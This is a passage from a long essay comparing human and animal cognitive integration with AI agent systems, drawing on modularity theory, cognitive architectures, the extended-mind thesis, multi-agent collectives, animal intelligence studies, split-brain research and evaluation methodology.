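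Carruthers proposes that language combines ideas from different specialised modules. The modules send their conclusions to the language system, which can join them in one sentence because grammar allows words about any subject to go together. When a person says the sentence silently, the comprehension system processes it like heard speech and makes its content available to the modules, which can draw further conclusions. On this account, the sentence is the combined thought rather than a report of an earlier one. Carruthers doubts that mental pictures could do the same job, because vision sends information to the conceptual modules but receives none back. He also cites archaeological evidence that early humans made sophisticated stone tools but none from bone or antler, as if they never combined what they knew about animals with what they knew about toolmaking.

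This theory would strengthen the resemblance between integrated minds and compound AI systems, whose parts mostly exchange text. If sentences unify the human mind, passing a document between a model and a memory store uses the same method. But Carruthers's account also requires specialised parts that can draw new conclusions from the sentence when it comes back, which a second language model can do and a calculator can't.

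### Finding a corner after losing one's bearings

The best-known evidence for the language theory began with a 1986 experiment on rats by the psychologist Ken Cheng. He let the rats find food in a corner of a rectangular box, then took them out, disoriented them and put them back with the food hidden. The shape of the box could not distinguish the correct corner from the one diagonally opposite, since both might have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. Smells and the brightness of the walls could have identified the correct corner, but the rats searched both about equally. Rats use such cues in other tasks, so Cheng inferred that a "geometric module" with no access to smell or brightness was guiding them.

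Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke tried a similar task on children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child watched someone hide an object in a corner of a small rectangular room, then had their eyes covered while a parent turned them around. The children searched the two corners that fitted the shape of the room, and giving the room one blue wall did not help them choose between the two. Adults in the room with the blue wall went to the correct corner.

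Children began to find objects to the left or right of a coloured wall at about six, when many were starting to use the words "left" and "right". Among five- to seven-year-olds, success correlated with producing phrases that used these words, but not with age, vocabulary or nonverbal intelligence. Because this was only a correlation, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, interfered with language directly. Sixteen students each watched an experimenter hide some keys, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and pointed to where they thought the keys were. In one condition they also repeated recorded newspaper articles aloud as they heard them.

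Without the speech task, the students usually found the keys. While repeating speech, they still chose the two corners that fitted the room's shape, but they no longer favoured the one with the right colour. People who tapped along to a changing rhythm used the blue wall normally, although tapping was at least as demanding as repeating speech in a separate test of visual search. In further experiments, people repeating speech could notice and remember both colour and shape but failed to combine them. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that combining the two depends on language.

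Later results make that conclusion hard to accept. *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* points out that toddlers succeed in a room four times as large, and that the language theory can't explain why size should matter. Children also improve before and after the age at which language is supposed to make the difference. Pigeons and fish, which have no language, have also solved versions of the task. Language therefore can't be necessary for combining shape with colour, though the students' errors suggest that adults rely on it in at least some conditions. In *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, Carruthers makes the more modest claim that language accounts for only some of the flexibility of human thinking. On that view, text is one possible means of integration among several.

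### Architectures built to be whole minds

Engineers have also tried to build minds from specified parts. In 1973 Allen Newell complained that psychologists studied one narrow effect after another and that the results never added up to a theory of the whole mind. He wanted a single program that would use the same fixed mechanisms for every task. Such a set of mechanisms is called a cognitive architecture, and researchers have proposed more than a hundred.

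Newell built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar holds the current situation in working memory, proposes steps called operators, and selects one. If an agent delivering a parcel reaches a fork and has no reason to prefer either road, Soar registers a tie, one of several types of *impasse*, and opens a sub-problem with its own workspace. There the agent can simulate taking each road and find that one ends at a locked gate. Soar returns the answer to the original problem, and a process called chunking turns it into a rule. The next time, the agent takes the open road without deliberating.

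ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is designed to predict how people behave, including how long they take. Small buffers hold the current goal, what the person perceives and whatever memory has just supplied. Rules that match the buffers compete, and the one with the highest learned usefulness tends to win. Each memory has an activation A, which rises with recent and frequent use, and the time needed to retrieve it is

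T = F e^(−A)

where F is a scaling constant. Raising A by 0.7 roughly halves the time. The same quantity also affects whether retrieval succeeds at all, so a single mechanism accounts for both slowness and forgetting.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described the features that such architectures had come to share, now called the common model of cognition. The model has components for perception and movement, a working memory, and separate long-term memories for facts and for skills. Each cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds in people, selects a single action, and complex behaviour builds up over many cycles.

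The CoALA framework, which Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, describes language agents in similar terms. It divides their actions into external ones, such as running a command, and three internal ones. *Retrieval* reads from long-term memory, *reasoning* changes working memory, and *learning* writes to long-term memory. In each round of the decision loop, the agent proposes and evaluates possible actions, selects one and carries it out.

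| Function | In Soar or ACT-R | In a language agent, according to CoALA |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Working memory or buffers | The prompt and other data the scaffold keeps at hand |
| Facts | Store searched by activation | Text store or database |
| Past events | Soar's episodic memory | Log of earlier experience |
| Skills | If-then rules | The model's weights and the scaffold's code |
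| Choice of action | One operator or rule at a time | Propose, evaluate, select, execute |

### Where language agents depart from the older designs

*Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) compares the two traditions more closely by looking for recurring solutions, called cognitive design patterns. One is commitment, in which many older architectures propose several goals or actions, commit to one, and later reconsider it if the situation changes. ReAct, an early and influential method for language agents, has the model write a thought, act and observe the result, but has no separate step for committing to a plan. Wray and colleagues ask whether adding one would improve its reasoning.

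They also compare the Smallville agents' memory with human episodic memory, memory of events in one's own life. Human memories record the setting of an event, so walking into a childhood home can bring back what happened there. The agents retrieve entries partly by similarity of meaning, and they can't deliberately construct a cue to search for something they have forgotten. They also don't divide experience into natural episodes, because reflection starts after a fixed number of observations.

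In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined ten older architectures and forty-two recent systems, with a cutoff date of 26 July 2026. They scored how deeply each old mechanism had been reproduced. At D0 it is reproduced in name only, at D3 it is a rule that runs automatically, and at D4 experience improves that rule. For example, a text field labelled "intention" might reach D2, but would reach D3 only if it constrained what the agent does next.

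Many individual mechanisms scored highly. Some agents learn which memories to keep, and others turn successful behaviour into reusable skills. The largest gaps were in the connections between mechanisms. A system called PALADIN identifies the type of a tool error and chooses a remedy, Shepherd can return to an earlier state and try a different branch, and Reflexion uses past failures to change later attempts. Soar does all of this in one connected process, whereas no system that Fan and Lan reviewed did. They identified five missing combinations:

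- *Memory.* One rule would weigh how accessible an item is, how long it takes to retrieve, how useful it is for the next action and what it costs to keep.
- *Failure.* Each type of failure would open a protected sub-problem, and its solution would become a rule for similar cases.
- *Workspace.* Items would compete for a broadcast, and the results would train the system's later choices about what to admit.
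- *Commitment.* A goal would persist until there was an explicit reason to reconsider it, while the agent could change its method at any time.
- *Uncertainty.* One estimate would follow a decision through memory, planning and tool use, and could interrupt or stop the work.

A sixth gap was dropped during the review because a system called GraSP already combined choosing skills, checking each step, repairing errors and returning to general planning when repairs failed.

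Fan and Lan plausibly attribute the remaining gaps to developers designing memory, scheduling and error handling as replaceable parts with separate interfaces, so that a memory policy can't interrupt a tool scheduler unless the two share a record of the system's state. This hi-fi kind of modularity makes parts easy to exchange but can make them harder to integrate. Biological modules may avoid this problem if, as Carruthers expects, they share parts and were cobbled together from whatever evolution had available. The scores are provisional because only one person assigned them, and Fan and Lan have not tested whether closing the gaps would improve performance.

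### What a matching diagram is worth

Soar and ACT-R both fit the common model but handle failure, memory and learning differently. A language agent that fits the same diagram could differ from both of them, and from people, at least as much as they differ from each other. The case for ACT-R as a description of human memory depends on its predictions about when people will recall slowly or forget. A typical agent's retrieval time depends on the database and the network, so a fact it last used a year ago need not take longer to retrieve. Fan and Lan note that even if two systems behave alike, the processes behind the behaviour may differ.

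The absence of a component from a system's design is also weak evidence that the system lacks the corresponding ability. Most older architectures have a fixed flow of control that an observer can read from the design. Wray and colleagues write that computation in language models "intermixes content and control". A model trained on long tasks might keep to a plan and abandon it at a sensible moment even though its scaffold has no component for commitment. Fan and Lan's scores cover mechanisms documented in software, so they could miss such an ability in the model's weights.

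Experiments would be more informative than comparisons of diagrams. Fan and Lan propose adding one missing connection at a time while keeping the model, prompt, tools and budget fixed. If an agent with Soar's link between failure and learning repeated its mistakes less often than the same agent without it, the link would be adding something the model did not already provide.

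## The case for counting tools and external memory as part of the mind

Fodor, Baars and Carruthers disagreed about how a mind is organised, but all three looked for it inside the head. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook or a computer can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. If they are right, an AI system isn't a mere assembly just because it keeps its notes in a separate file and does its arithmetic in a separate program.

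### Tetris and Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before deciding where to put it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's rotation of a shape as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same job outside the player's head.

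They draw from this the parity principle, under which something outside the head is part of the cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive inside the head. The principle makes location irrelevant, but it doesn't settle what counts as cognitive. A sceptic who is sure that the button plays no part in thinking can reason in reverse and conclude that the implant doesn't either. So the argument depends heavily on whether the examples are convincing.

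The best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook. A twin of Otto's with an identical brain, but a notebook that gave the address as 51st Street, would walk there instead. Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook would add an extra step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

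Four features of the case persuade Clark and Chalmers that the notebook holds beliefs:

- *Constant use.* Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- *Ready access.* He can get at the information without difficulty.
- *Automatic trust.* He accepts what he reads there without checking it.
- *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information earlier, and wrote it down for that reason.

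They are unsure about the last, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. They think a slow connection is no obstacle, and neither is an occasional interruption, because Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps.

### An agent's notes, search engine and code interpreter

A notes file is the closest thing an AI agent has to Otto's notebook. Suppose that on Monday a programming agent discovers that a project's tests work only with an old version of a database, and writes this in the file. On Tuesday a new session starts with none of Monday's conversation in the context window, and the model's weights haven't changed, so the file is the only record of the discovery.

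| Condition | Notes file | Search tool | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, if the scaffold loads it every time; doubtful if the model must remember to open it | Only when the model decides to search | Varies with the task and the model's training |
| Ready access | Yes, while the file is short or easy to search | The tool is at hand, but the right page may not be | Yes, within a session |
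| Automatic trust | Usually, though other people or programs may be able to edit the file | No, since pages can be wrong or contradict one another | Yes for the arithmetic, less so for the program the model wrote |
| Past endorsement | Yes, for notes the model wrote | No | Doesn't apply, because it stores no beliefs |

The notes file is a good candidate for part of the agent's mind, provided the scaffold delivers it reliably and its contents affect what the agent does. One weakness is that someone else can change it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that a stranger had forged, and leave the question open. An agent that keeps its notes in a shared folder routinely faces that situation.

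The search tool does badly on these criteria. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of them even for people, except those who were unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them. According to New Scientist, Clark is now also concerned that people who extend their minds into online AI services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

A code interpreter is more like the Tetris button than the notebook. If a model worked out a long sum in its own layers, we would count that work as part of whatever thinking it does, so by the parity principle we should count the interpreter's work too. Training can strengthen the case. Clark and Chalmers point out that a child's brain develops around tools that are always there and learns to do its share of a joint task. NVIDIA's developers did something similar when they rewarded a model for solving problems it could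 hardly solve without cropping and zooming. A model trained this way is a better candidate for an extended mind than one given an unfamiliar tool in its prompt.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examine a real case in *ChatGPT, extended*: "Digital Andy", a retrieval system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. It draws on 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, and answers with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already ageing when they ran their tests in December 2023. They asked 20 questions with retrieval on and off. Without retrieval, and with only a standard prompt, the model didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware" and treated a question about Otto as one about the German name.

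They nevertheless concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system, and raised two problems. One is redundancy. When they switched retrieval off but told the model to impersonate Clark, it answered both of those questions correctly, so the model already contained the answers. Otto presumably doesn't have the address in his head. The other problem is agency, because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas an outside program did the searching for Digital Andy.

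Neither problem applies in every case. The fact that Clark had a cat called Lolo came up only with retrieval in small chunks, and Monday's note about the database isn't in any model's training data. The agency problem has shrunk since 2023, because a model such as the one in Codex itself decides when to open a file.

### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the main objection to this view. They accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that this makes it part of his mind, because something can affect a process without being part of it. A diver depends on an air tank whose valve responds to every breath, but only the diver breathes. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive" that would separate parts of the mind from aids to it. They propose that thoughts have meaning of their own, while ink on a page has meaning only because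 people interpret it. They also note that human memory has patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list than for the middle.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never relied on coupling alone. The notebook counts because it guides Otto's actions as memory guides Inga's, whereas the tank doesn't do what lungs do. Clark has also answered the point about meaning. He argues that someone who pictures overlapping circles to reason about sets is plainly thinking, although the circles stand for sets only by convention. Nor does the notebook need to share the habits of human memory, since a person who recalled the middle of a list just as well as the ends would still be remembering.

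Other defenders do not insist that outside resources resemble the brain's own. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of the theory, which holds that outside resources matter because they complement what the brain can do alone. A notebook keeps an address unchanged for years, which Otto's memory does badly. On this view, such differences don't count against the theory, but it is harder to say why any useful aid would not count as part of the mind.

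Experiments may not settle whether external memory is part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that taking away Otto's notebook would lower his competence, just as removing part of his brain would. But *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended mind with a rival view, embedded cognition, whose supporters deny that any of the surroundings are literally parts of a mind. They would also expect Otto to do worse without the notebook. Similarly, if an agent fails without its notes file, that shows it depends on the file, which both sides already accept.

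Adams and Aizawa's objection about meaning loses its force against AI systems. The text in a database gets its meaning from human readers, but many sceptics would say the same of everything in the language model, so this can't distinguish the model from the database. Their objection about process still applies, because a retriever and the model's own attention select information in different ways.

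### Whether there is a mind to extend

Otto could think before he had the notebook. He wants to see the exhibition, understands what he reads and decides to go, and the notebook only supplies an address. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" even when thinking spreads beyond it. His *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) also puts people at the centre by presenting the building of "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature. On this view, ChatGPT could become part of its user's mind without having a mind of its own.

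*Extended Cognition and the Internet* also proposes the reverse arrangement, with a machine at the centre and people among its resources. This would be an extended mind only if the machine already had a mind, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act for evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions, and make a case that the models have them. Chalmers prefers the term "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had beliefs. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) quotes his admission that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them. Congdon adds that prompting a model to play a villain immediately inverts its quasi-beliefs, which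 makes them look more like predictions about a scene than convictions.

Smart and colleagues suggest that readers who doubt that models think can call the retrieval loop extended computation. This keeps the reasoning about parts and wholes but drops the conclusion that a mind has been extended. The whole system could also have a mind even though none of its parts does, as in Minsky's society of mind. But Otto's case can't show this, because it adds a notebook to a person who already has beliefs.

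But a centre needn't be a mind. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) treats agents and tools as the same kind of system, each with a memory, a set of operations and a policy for choosing what to do. The agent is the one that holds the policy and sets the goal. In the Codex example, the model chose the steps, but the user wanted the diagram. By Krakauer's definition, the centre is therefore split between them, and the model's notes could be part of the user's extended mind as easily as its own. In his mathematical model, the tool can also become the agent if the goal is uncertain and the tool is better at choosing.

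### Which thing would be the mind

Even if a language model has something like beliefs, it isn't obvious which thing has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he is looking for something that processes the messages, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has a coherent set of apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones we attribute to it.

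The weights fail this test because they are an abstract set of numbers, they don't change during a conversation, and the model they define behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware also fails, because one conversation may move between several servers, and each server handles many conversations at once. A better candidate is the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single computer holds it. But some services also switch models during a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the *thread*, a chain of steps, each of which inherits the conversation so far.

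The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts through the conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument that one step might run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, connected only by a text record. In mixture-of-experts models, routers choose experts token by token, and all the tokens share the same attention layers, whereas Birch describes these models as sending each query to a separately trained sub-network.

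Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text connects the steps. The model saves the keys and values that attention computes for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 can draw on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 links. Some of these links carry something like an intention. When Claude had to write a second line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and steered the words that followed.

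If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually recomputes these states from the transcript, with almost identical results. A different model would compute its own states and might finish the couplet with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another, and they favour the virtual instance over the thread. Congdon's objection to threads also poses a problem for their view. He expects that two models taking turns at every token would still produce a coherent answer, and it would be strange to count a new mind for each token.

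Keeling and Street would place the mind in the conversation. They think a chatbot's character arises between the user and the model, as each works out what the other expects, so it can survive a change of model. They compare this with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons. The players' minds explain everything their characters do, so the characters don't need minds of their own, but Keeling and Street reject the same conclusion for chatbots. Their proposal explains why the character seems continuous, but it is less useful for judging how an AI system is organised, because the user helps sustain the character.

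None of these candidates includes a notes file that outlasts the conversation. Clark and Chalmers would presumably include it, since they conclude that Otto himself is a combination of organism and notebook. Long tasks strengthen the case for including it. After Codex compacts a conversation, no server can rebuild the previous states exactly from what is left, and the notes may preserve more of the earlier work than the model's current states do.

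The choice of unit also affects how integrated the system looks. Two copies of a model share their learning but not their conversations, so counting the notes as part of the mind adds a channel between them. If both copies write in the same file, it is also unclear whether they are one mind or two minds sharing notes.

### A mind made of many agents

Two agents that share a notebook form a small collective. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, which they define as the ability to perform any task that humans routinely can, may first appear in a large collective. Under their "patchwork" hypothesis, no single agent would be general, but a network of specialists could be, because each would pass on the tasks that others do better.

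Their example is a network of agents that produces a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. A new orchestrator that matched tasks to agents better could make such a network more capable quite suddenly. The network might also work without an orchestrator, if agents could find one another and trade skills directly.

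Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models failed at software tasks longer than about three hours. That part of their argument is dated, because single agents have since become much better at long tasks. Their economic argument has held up better. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will keep using cheaper specialists, and someone will have to coordinate them. Whether a team outperforms its best member is a separate, experimental question.

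Even a fully general network might not be a thinker. Tomašev and colleagues call such a network a "state of affairs" instead of an entity, and allow that it could resemble either a corporation or a financial market. They would count a network as general if it routinely solved problems that none of its members could solve, across enough different subjects. A market could pass that test without having any plans of its own. Its prices can reflect what thousands of traders know, although no single trader knows it all.

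In the financial example, the best candidate for a thinker is agent A, with the other agents as its tools. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs can be partly in someone else's head. They suggest that a regular customer's favourite waiter might hold the customer's beliefs about which meals he likes best. This requires a high degree of trust, reliance and access. An orchestrator that always used the same document reader might meet the standard, but one that used whichever reader was cheapest for each job would not.

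The harder case is a group with no such centre. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, on whose work Tomašev and colleagues draw, hold that a group can be an agent if it has beliefs and aims of its own. Voting alone doesn't give a group these. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to buy a company, and agree to do so if and only if its profits are real and its debts are manageable. One agent accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim then has majority support, but a majority votes against buying, so the group is inconsistent even though each agent is consistent.

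To count as one thinker, the group would need a procedure for noticing the contradiction and changing one of its views, and it would have to act on the revised view later. Markets have no such procedure. Companies and courts do, but they are slow, and much of what their members know never reaches the people who decide. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have an advantage here, because they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator could deal with every member directly. Such a network would be closer to a single mind than any company is, if its members used the extra information to correct the group's views and not just to trade faster.

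## The comparative case that integration differs between species and comes in degrees

The views described so far all start from adult humans. Fodor and Carruthers asked how people think across subjects, Baars asked how information spreads through their brains, and Clark and Chalmers asked where Otto's beliefs are located. Researchers who study other animals have reason to start elsewhere. An octopus solves problems with a nervous system organised very differently from ours, and a hyena can match a monkey at social tasks but shows no sign of the same ability in other tasks. These cases suggest that animals can be more or less integrated, and in different respects. An AI system need not match humans in every respect to be integrated to some degree.

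The psychologist Robert Sternberg criticizes judging other species by human standards in a commentary on *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of animal studies. He points out that tests designed for one group of people can mislead even about other people. When researchers asked Kpelle people in West Africa to sort objects, the Kpelle grouped the objects by use and seemed unable to group them by category. When the researchers asked them to sort the way a stupid person would, they sorted by category with no trouble.

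### General factors in mice, primates and birds

In people, abilities vary together strongly enough that a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in test scores. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 56 mice. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* recounts that they chose a genetically varied strain, so that the animals would differ, and five learning tasks that made different demands on the senses, movement and information processing. The tasks included learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and navigating by landmarks. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and one factor explained 38 percent of the differences.

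Other studies have had mixed results. Every row of this table except the last comes from Burkart and colleagues. The song sparrow results come from *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which treats song sparrows as an exception among birds and suggests that their scores may have been unreliable from year to year.

| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice (2003) | 5 learning tasks | One factor, 38% of variation |
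| 60 mice (2003) | 6 tasks, plus memory and control tasks | No general factor; the first factor explained 19.4% |
| 30 rhesus macaques (1997) | 6 tasks | One factor, 48% |
| 106 chimpanzees (2010) | 15 tasks | Two factors, one of them spatial |
| 99 chimpanzees (2014) | 13 tasks | A general factor, about half of it heritable |
| 99 apes and monkeys of seven species (2012) | 17 tasks | No general factor |
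| 16 New Zealand robins (2015) | 6 tasks | One factor, 34% |
| Song sparrows | Test battery | Two factors |

The two chimpanzee studies used nearly the same tests, so part of their disagreement must come from the analysis. The 2010 team sorted the tasks into domains beforehand and checked the scores against that scheme, while the 2014 team grouped the tasks based on the scores. Even within the 2014 data, a common step called rotation, which lines factors up with clusters of tests, made the general factor, *g*, seem to disappear. The 2010 team also tested 105 two-year-old children and found three factors and no *g*, although the evidence for *g* is strongest in humans. Failing to find *g* in a small sample of animals is therefore weak evidence that they lack it.

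Burkart and colleagues conclude, partly from comparisons between species, that the evidence favours general intelligence in mice and primates. Across 62 primate species, one factor explained 65 percent of the variation in how often researchers had recorded innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extraction of hidden food. David Shuker and four co-authors object in their commentary that researchers observe more animals in larger groups, which could raise the recorded rate of every behaviour at once.

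A deeper objection is that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Franck Ramus, another commentator, takes up an argument that Godfrey Thomson made in 1916. A small invented case shows how it works. Let a, b and c be three independent properties of the brain that vary equally, and let each of three tests depend on two of them:

Test 1 = a + b

Test 2 = b + c

Test 3 = a + c

Any two of the three tests share one ingredient, so their scores correlate at 0.5. A standard analysis would find one factor accounting for two thirds of the variation, although no ingredient affects all three tests. Ramus thinks real brains are like this at every level, since each gene influences several brain properties and each property influences several abilities. A completely modular mind could therefore produce a general factor. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural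 and artificial intelligence* points out that the factor also doesn't measure how general any one animal is.

Interventions can show more than correlations. In 2010 researchers gave 29 mice extensive training in working memory, and the mice's general learning scores rose, mostly because their selective attention had improved. Attention evidently contributes to many tasks, which is closer to what people mean by integration than a pattern in test scores is, though Ramus could count it as one more shared ingredient. Another group of commentators notes that studies in humans have not established that such training carries over to distant abilities. The most relevant test would be to teach an animal a solution in one domain, see whether it applies the solution in another, and compare that with its *g*. When Burkart and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this in rodents or primates.

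Their own model is a mixture. Some skills are *primary modules*, which evolution has largely fixed. A digging wasp that is interrupted while measuring a hole, for example, has to start the whole sequence again. Others are *secondary modules*, which an animal learns slowly by general means and then performs automatically, as when some apes come to see a stick as a possible tool. Both kinds are fast and effortless, so they look alike from outside. A specialised part in a trained network could likewise come from general learning, so finding one would not show that the network lacks general abilities.

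### An octopus and its arms

Each octopus arm has hundreds of suckers that can move independently and its own nerve cord, which *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* compares to a vertebrate's spinal cord. The brain seems to have no point-by-point map of this body. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, when researchers stimulated the brain's highest motor centres, several arms made the same movement, and the researchers could not get one particular arm to move.

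*Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* proposes that the brain broadcasts a general programme, and that each arm then works out where and how to carry it out using touch, taste and its sense of its own position. The best evidence is that an arm cut off from the brain can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and recoil from something harmful, with movements like those of a whole animal. Vertebrates do some of this too, since the spinal cord can run reflexes and the rhythm of walking with little help from the brain, but the octopus takes this arrangement further.

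The arms nevertheless work together. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* describes an experiment in which octopuses searched for an item hidden in a dome. They often used three to five arms at once to explore the inside and handle the item, while the other arms gripped the outside. The sweeping search movements may have needed little central control, but something had to divide these tasks among the arms. An octopus therefore appears to have common control over what its arms do, but much less over how each arm moves.

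Codex, the programming agent, has a similar division between choosing a step and carrying it out, but its shell does exactly what the command specifies, while an octopus arm adjusts the action to what it finds. An orchestrating model that gives another agent a goal and lets it work out the details would be closer to the octopus.

### Divided brains

Integration also varies among humans. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested these patients by flashing pictures or words to one side of the point they were looking at. Each half of the brain receives the opposite side of the scene, and speech usually depends on the left half. If the word "spoon" appeared on the left, a patient would typically report seeing nothing, yet the left hand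 could pick out a spoon by touch.

In Gazzaniga's best-known test, the left half of a patient's brain received a picture of a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed such answers to a left-brain "interpreter", which explains actions without access to their cause. Occasionally the hands conflict. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. They experience this as a misbehaving limb and don't report a second person inside them.

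Researchers disagree about what this means for the unity of the mind. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) presents three statements that can't all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; the operation leaves two separate streams of experience; and patients' experience is largely unified. Sperry rejected the third statement, but more recent work has supported it. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could respond to shapes anywhere in view, in speech or with either hand, but could not tell whether shapes on opposite sides matched. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues conclude that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

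Critics suspect that the halves of a split brain exchange information through remaining deeper connections, or that one half picks up cues from what the other makes the body do. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers with different views, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) found that split-brain surgery broadly disrupts perception and attention but seems to leave the control of action unified. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to decide whether patients have one mind or two, and suggested that the answer may lie in between.

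The question about experience can stay open here. As for the organisation of thought, split-brain patients are good evidence that shared access to information and common control don't always occur together in one person. Anyone who counts such a patient as one thinker can't deny that an AI system is one thinker merely because one of its parts lacks information that another has.

### Controls, simpler explanations and fair tests

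Animal researchers have spent more than a century learning how easily a test can mislead them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow their methods. She makes this case in a 2025 lecture, which she retells in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and in a 2026 article, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. She asks researchers to watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations with control experiments, vary the questions, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate ability from performance, and study failures. She objects that most AI evaluations report only accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

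The horse Clever Hans is her example of a control that reversed a conclusion. In Germany in 1904, Hans answered arithmetic questions and named composers by tapping a hoof. An official investigation found no trick, and he succeeded even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer and with questioners whose faces he couldn't see, and Hans failed in both cases. He was relying on small changes in the questioner's expression, rather than arithmetic, to know when to stop tapping, and he was skilled enough to read them even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

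Changing a test can also reveal an ability that an earlier test missed. In some small South American monkeys, males did worse than females at solving problems. Males spend more time watching for danger and care less about food, and the difference disappeared once researchers took into account whether an animal was attending to the task. Memory tests can similarly underestimate an animal. A monkey that chooses at random between two cups still gets the food half the time, so it has little reason to remember. With more cups, guessing works less often, so the monkey gains more by remembering and its score is a better guide to its memory.

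Such disputes can last for years. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. Another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced happily at the top only when it had been helped. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The original study's first author published a rebuttal, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this persistence, partly because conferences reward novelty.

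Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and urge researchers to stop giving AI systems human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. That would remove one source of error, but the new tests would need the same controls.

### Human-centred bias in tests of language models

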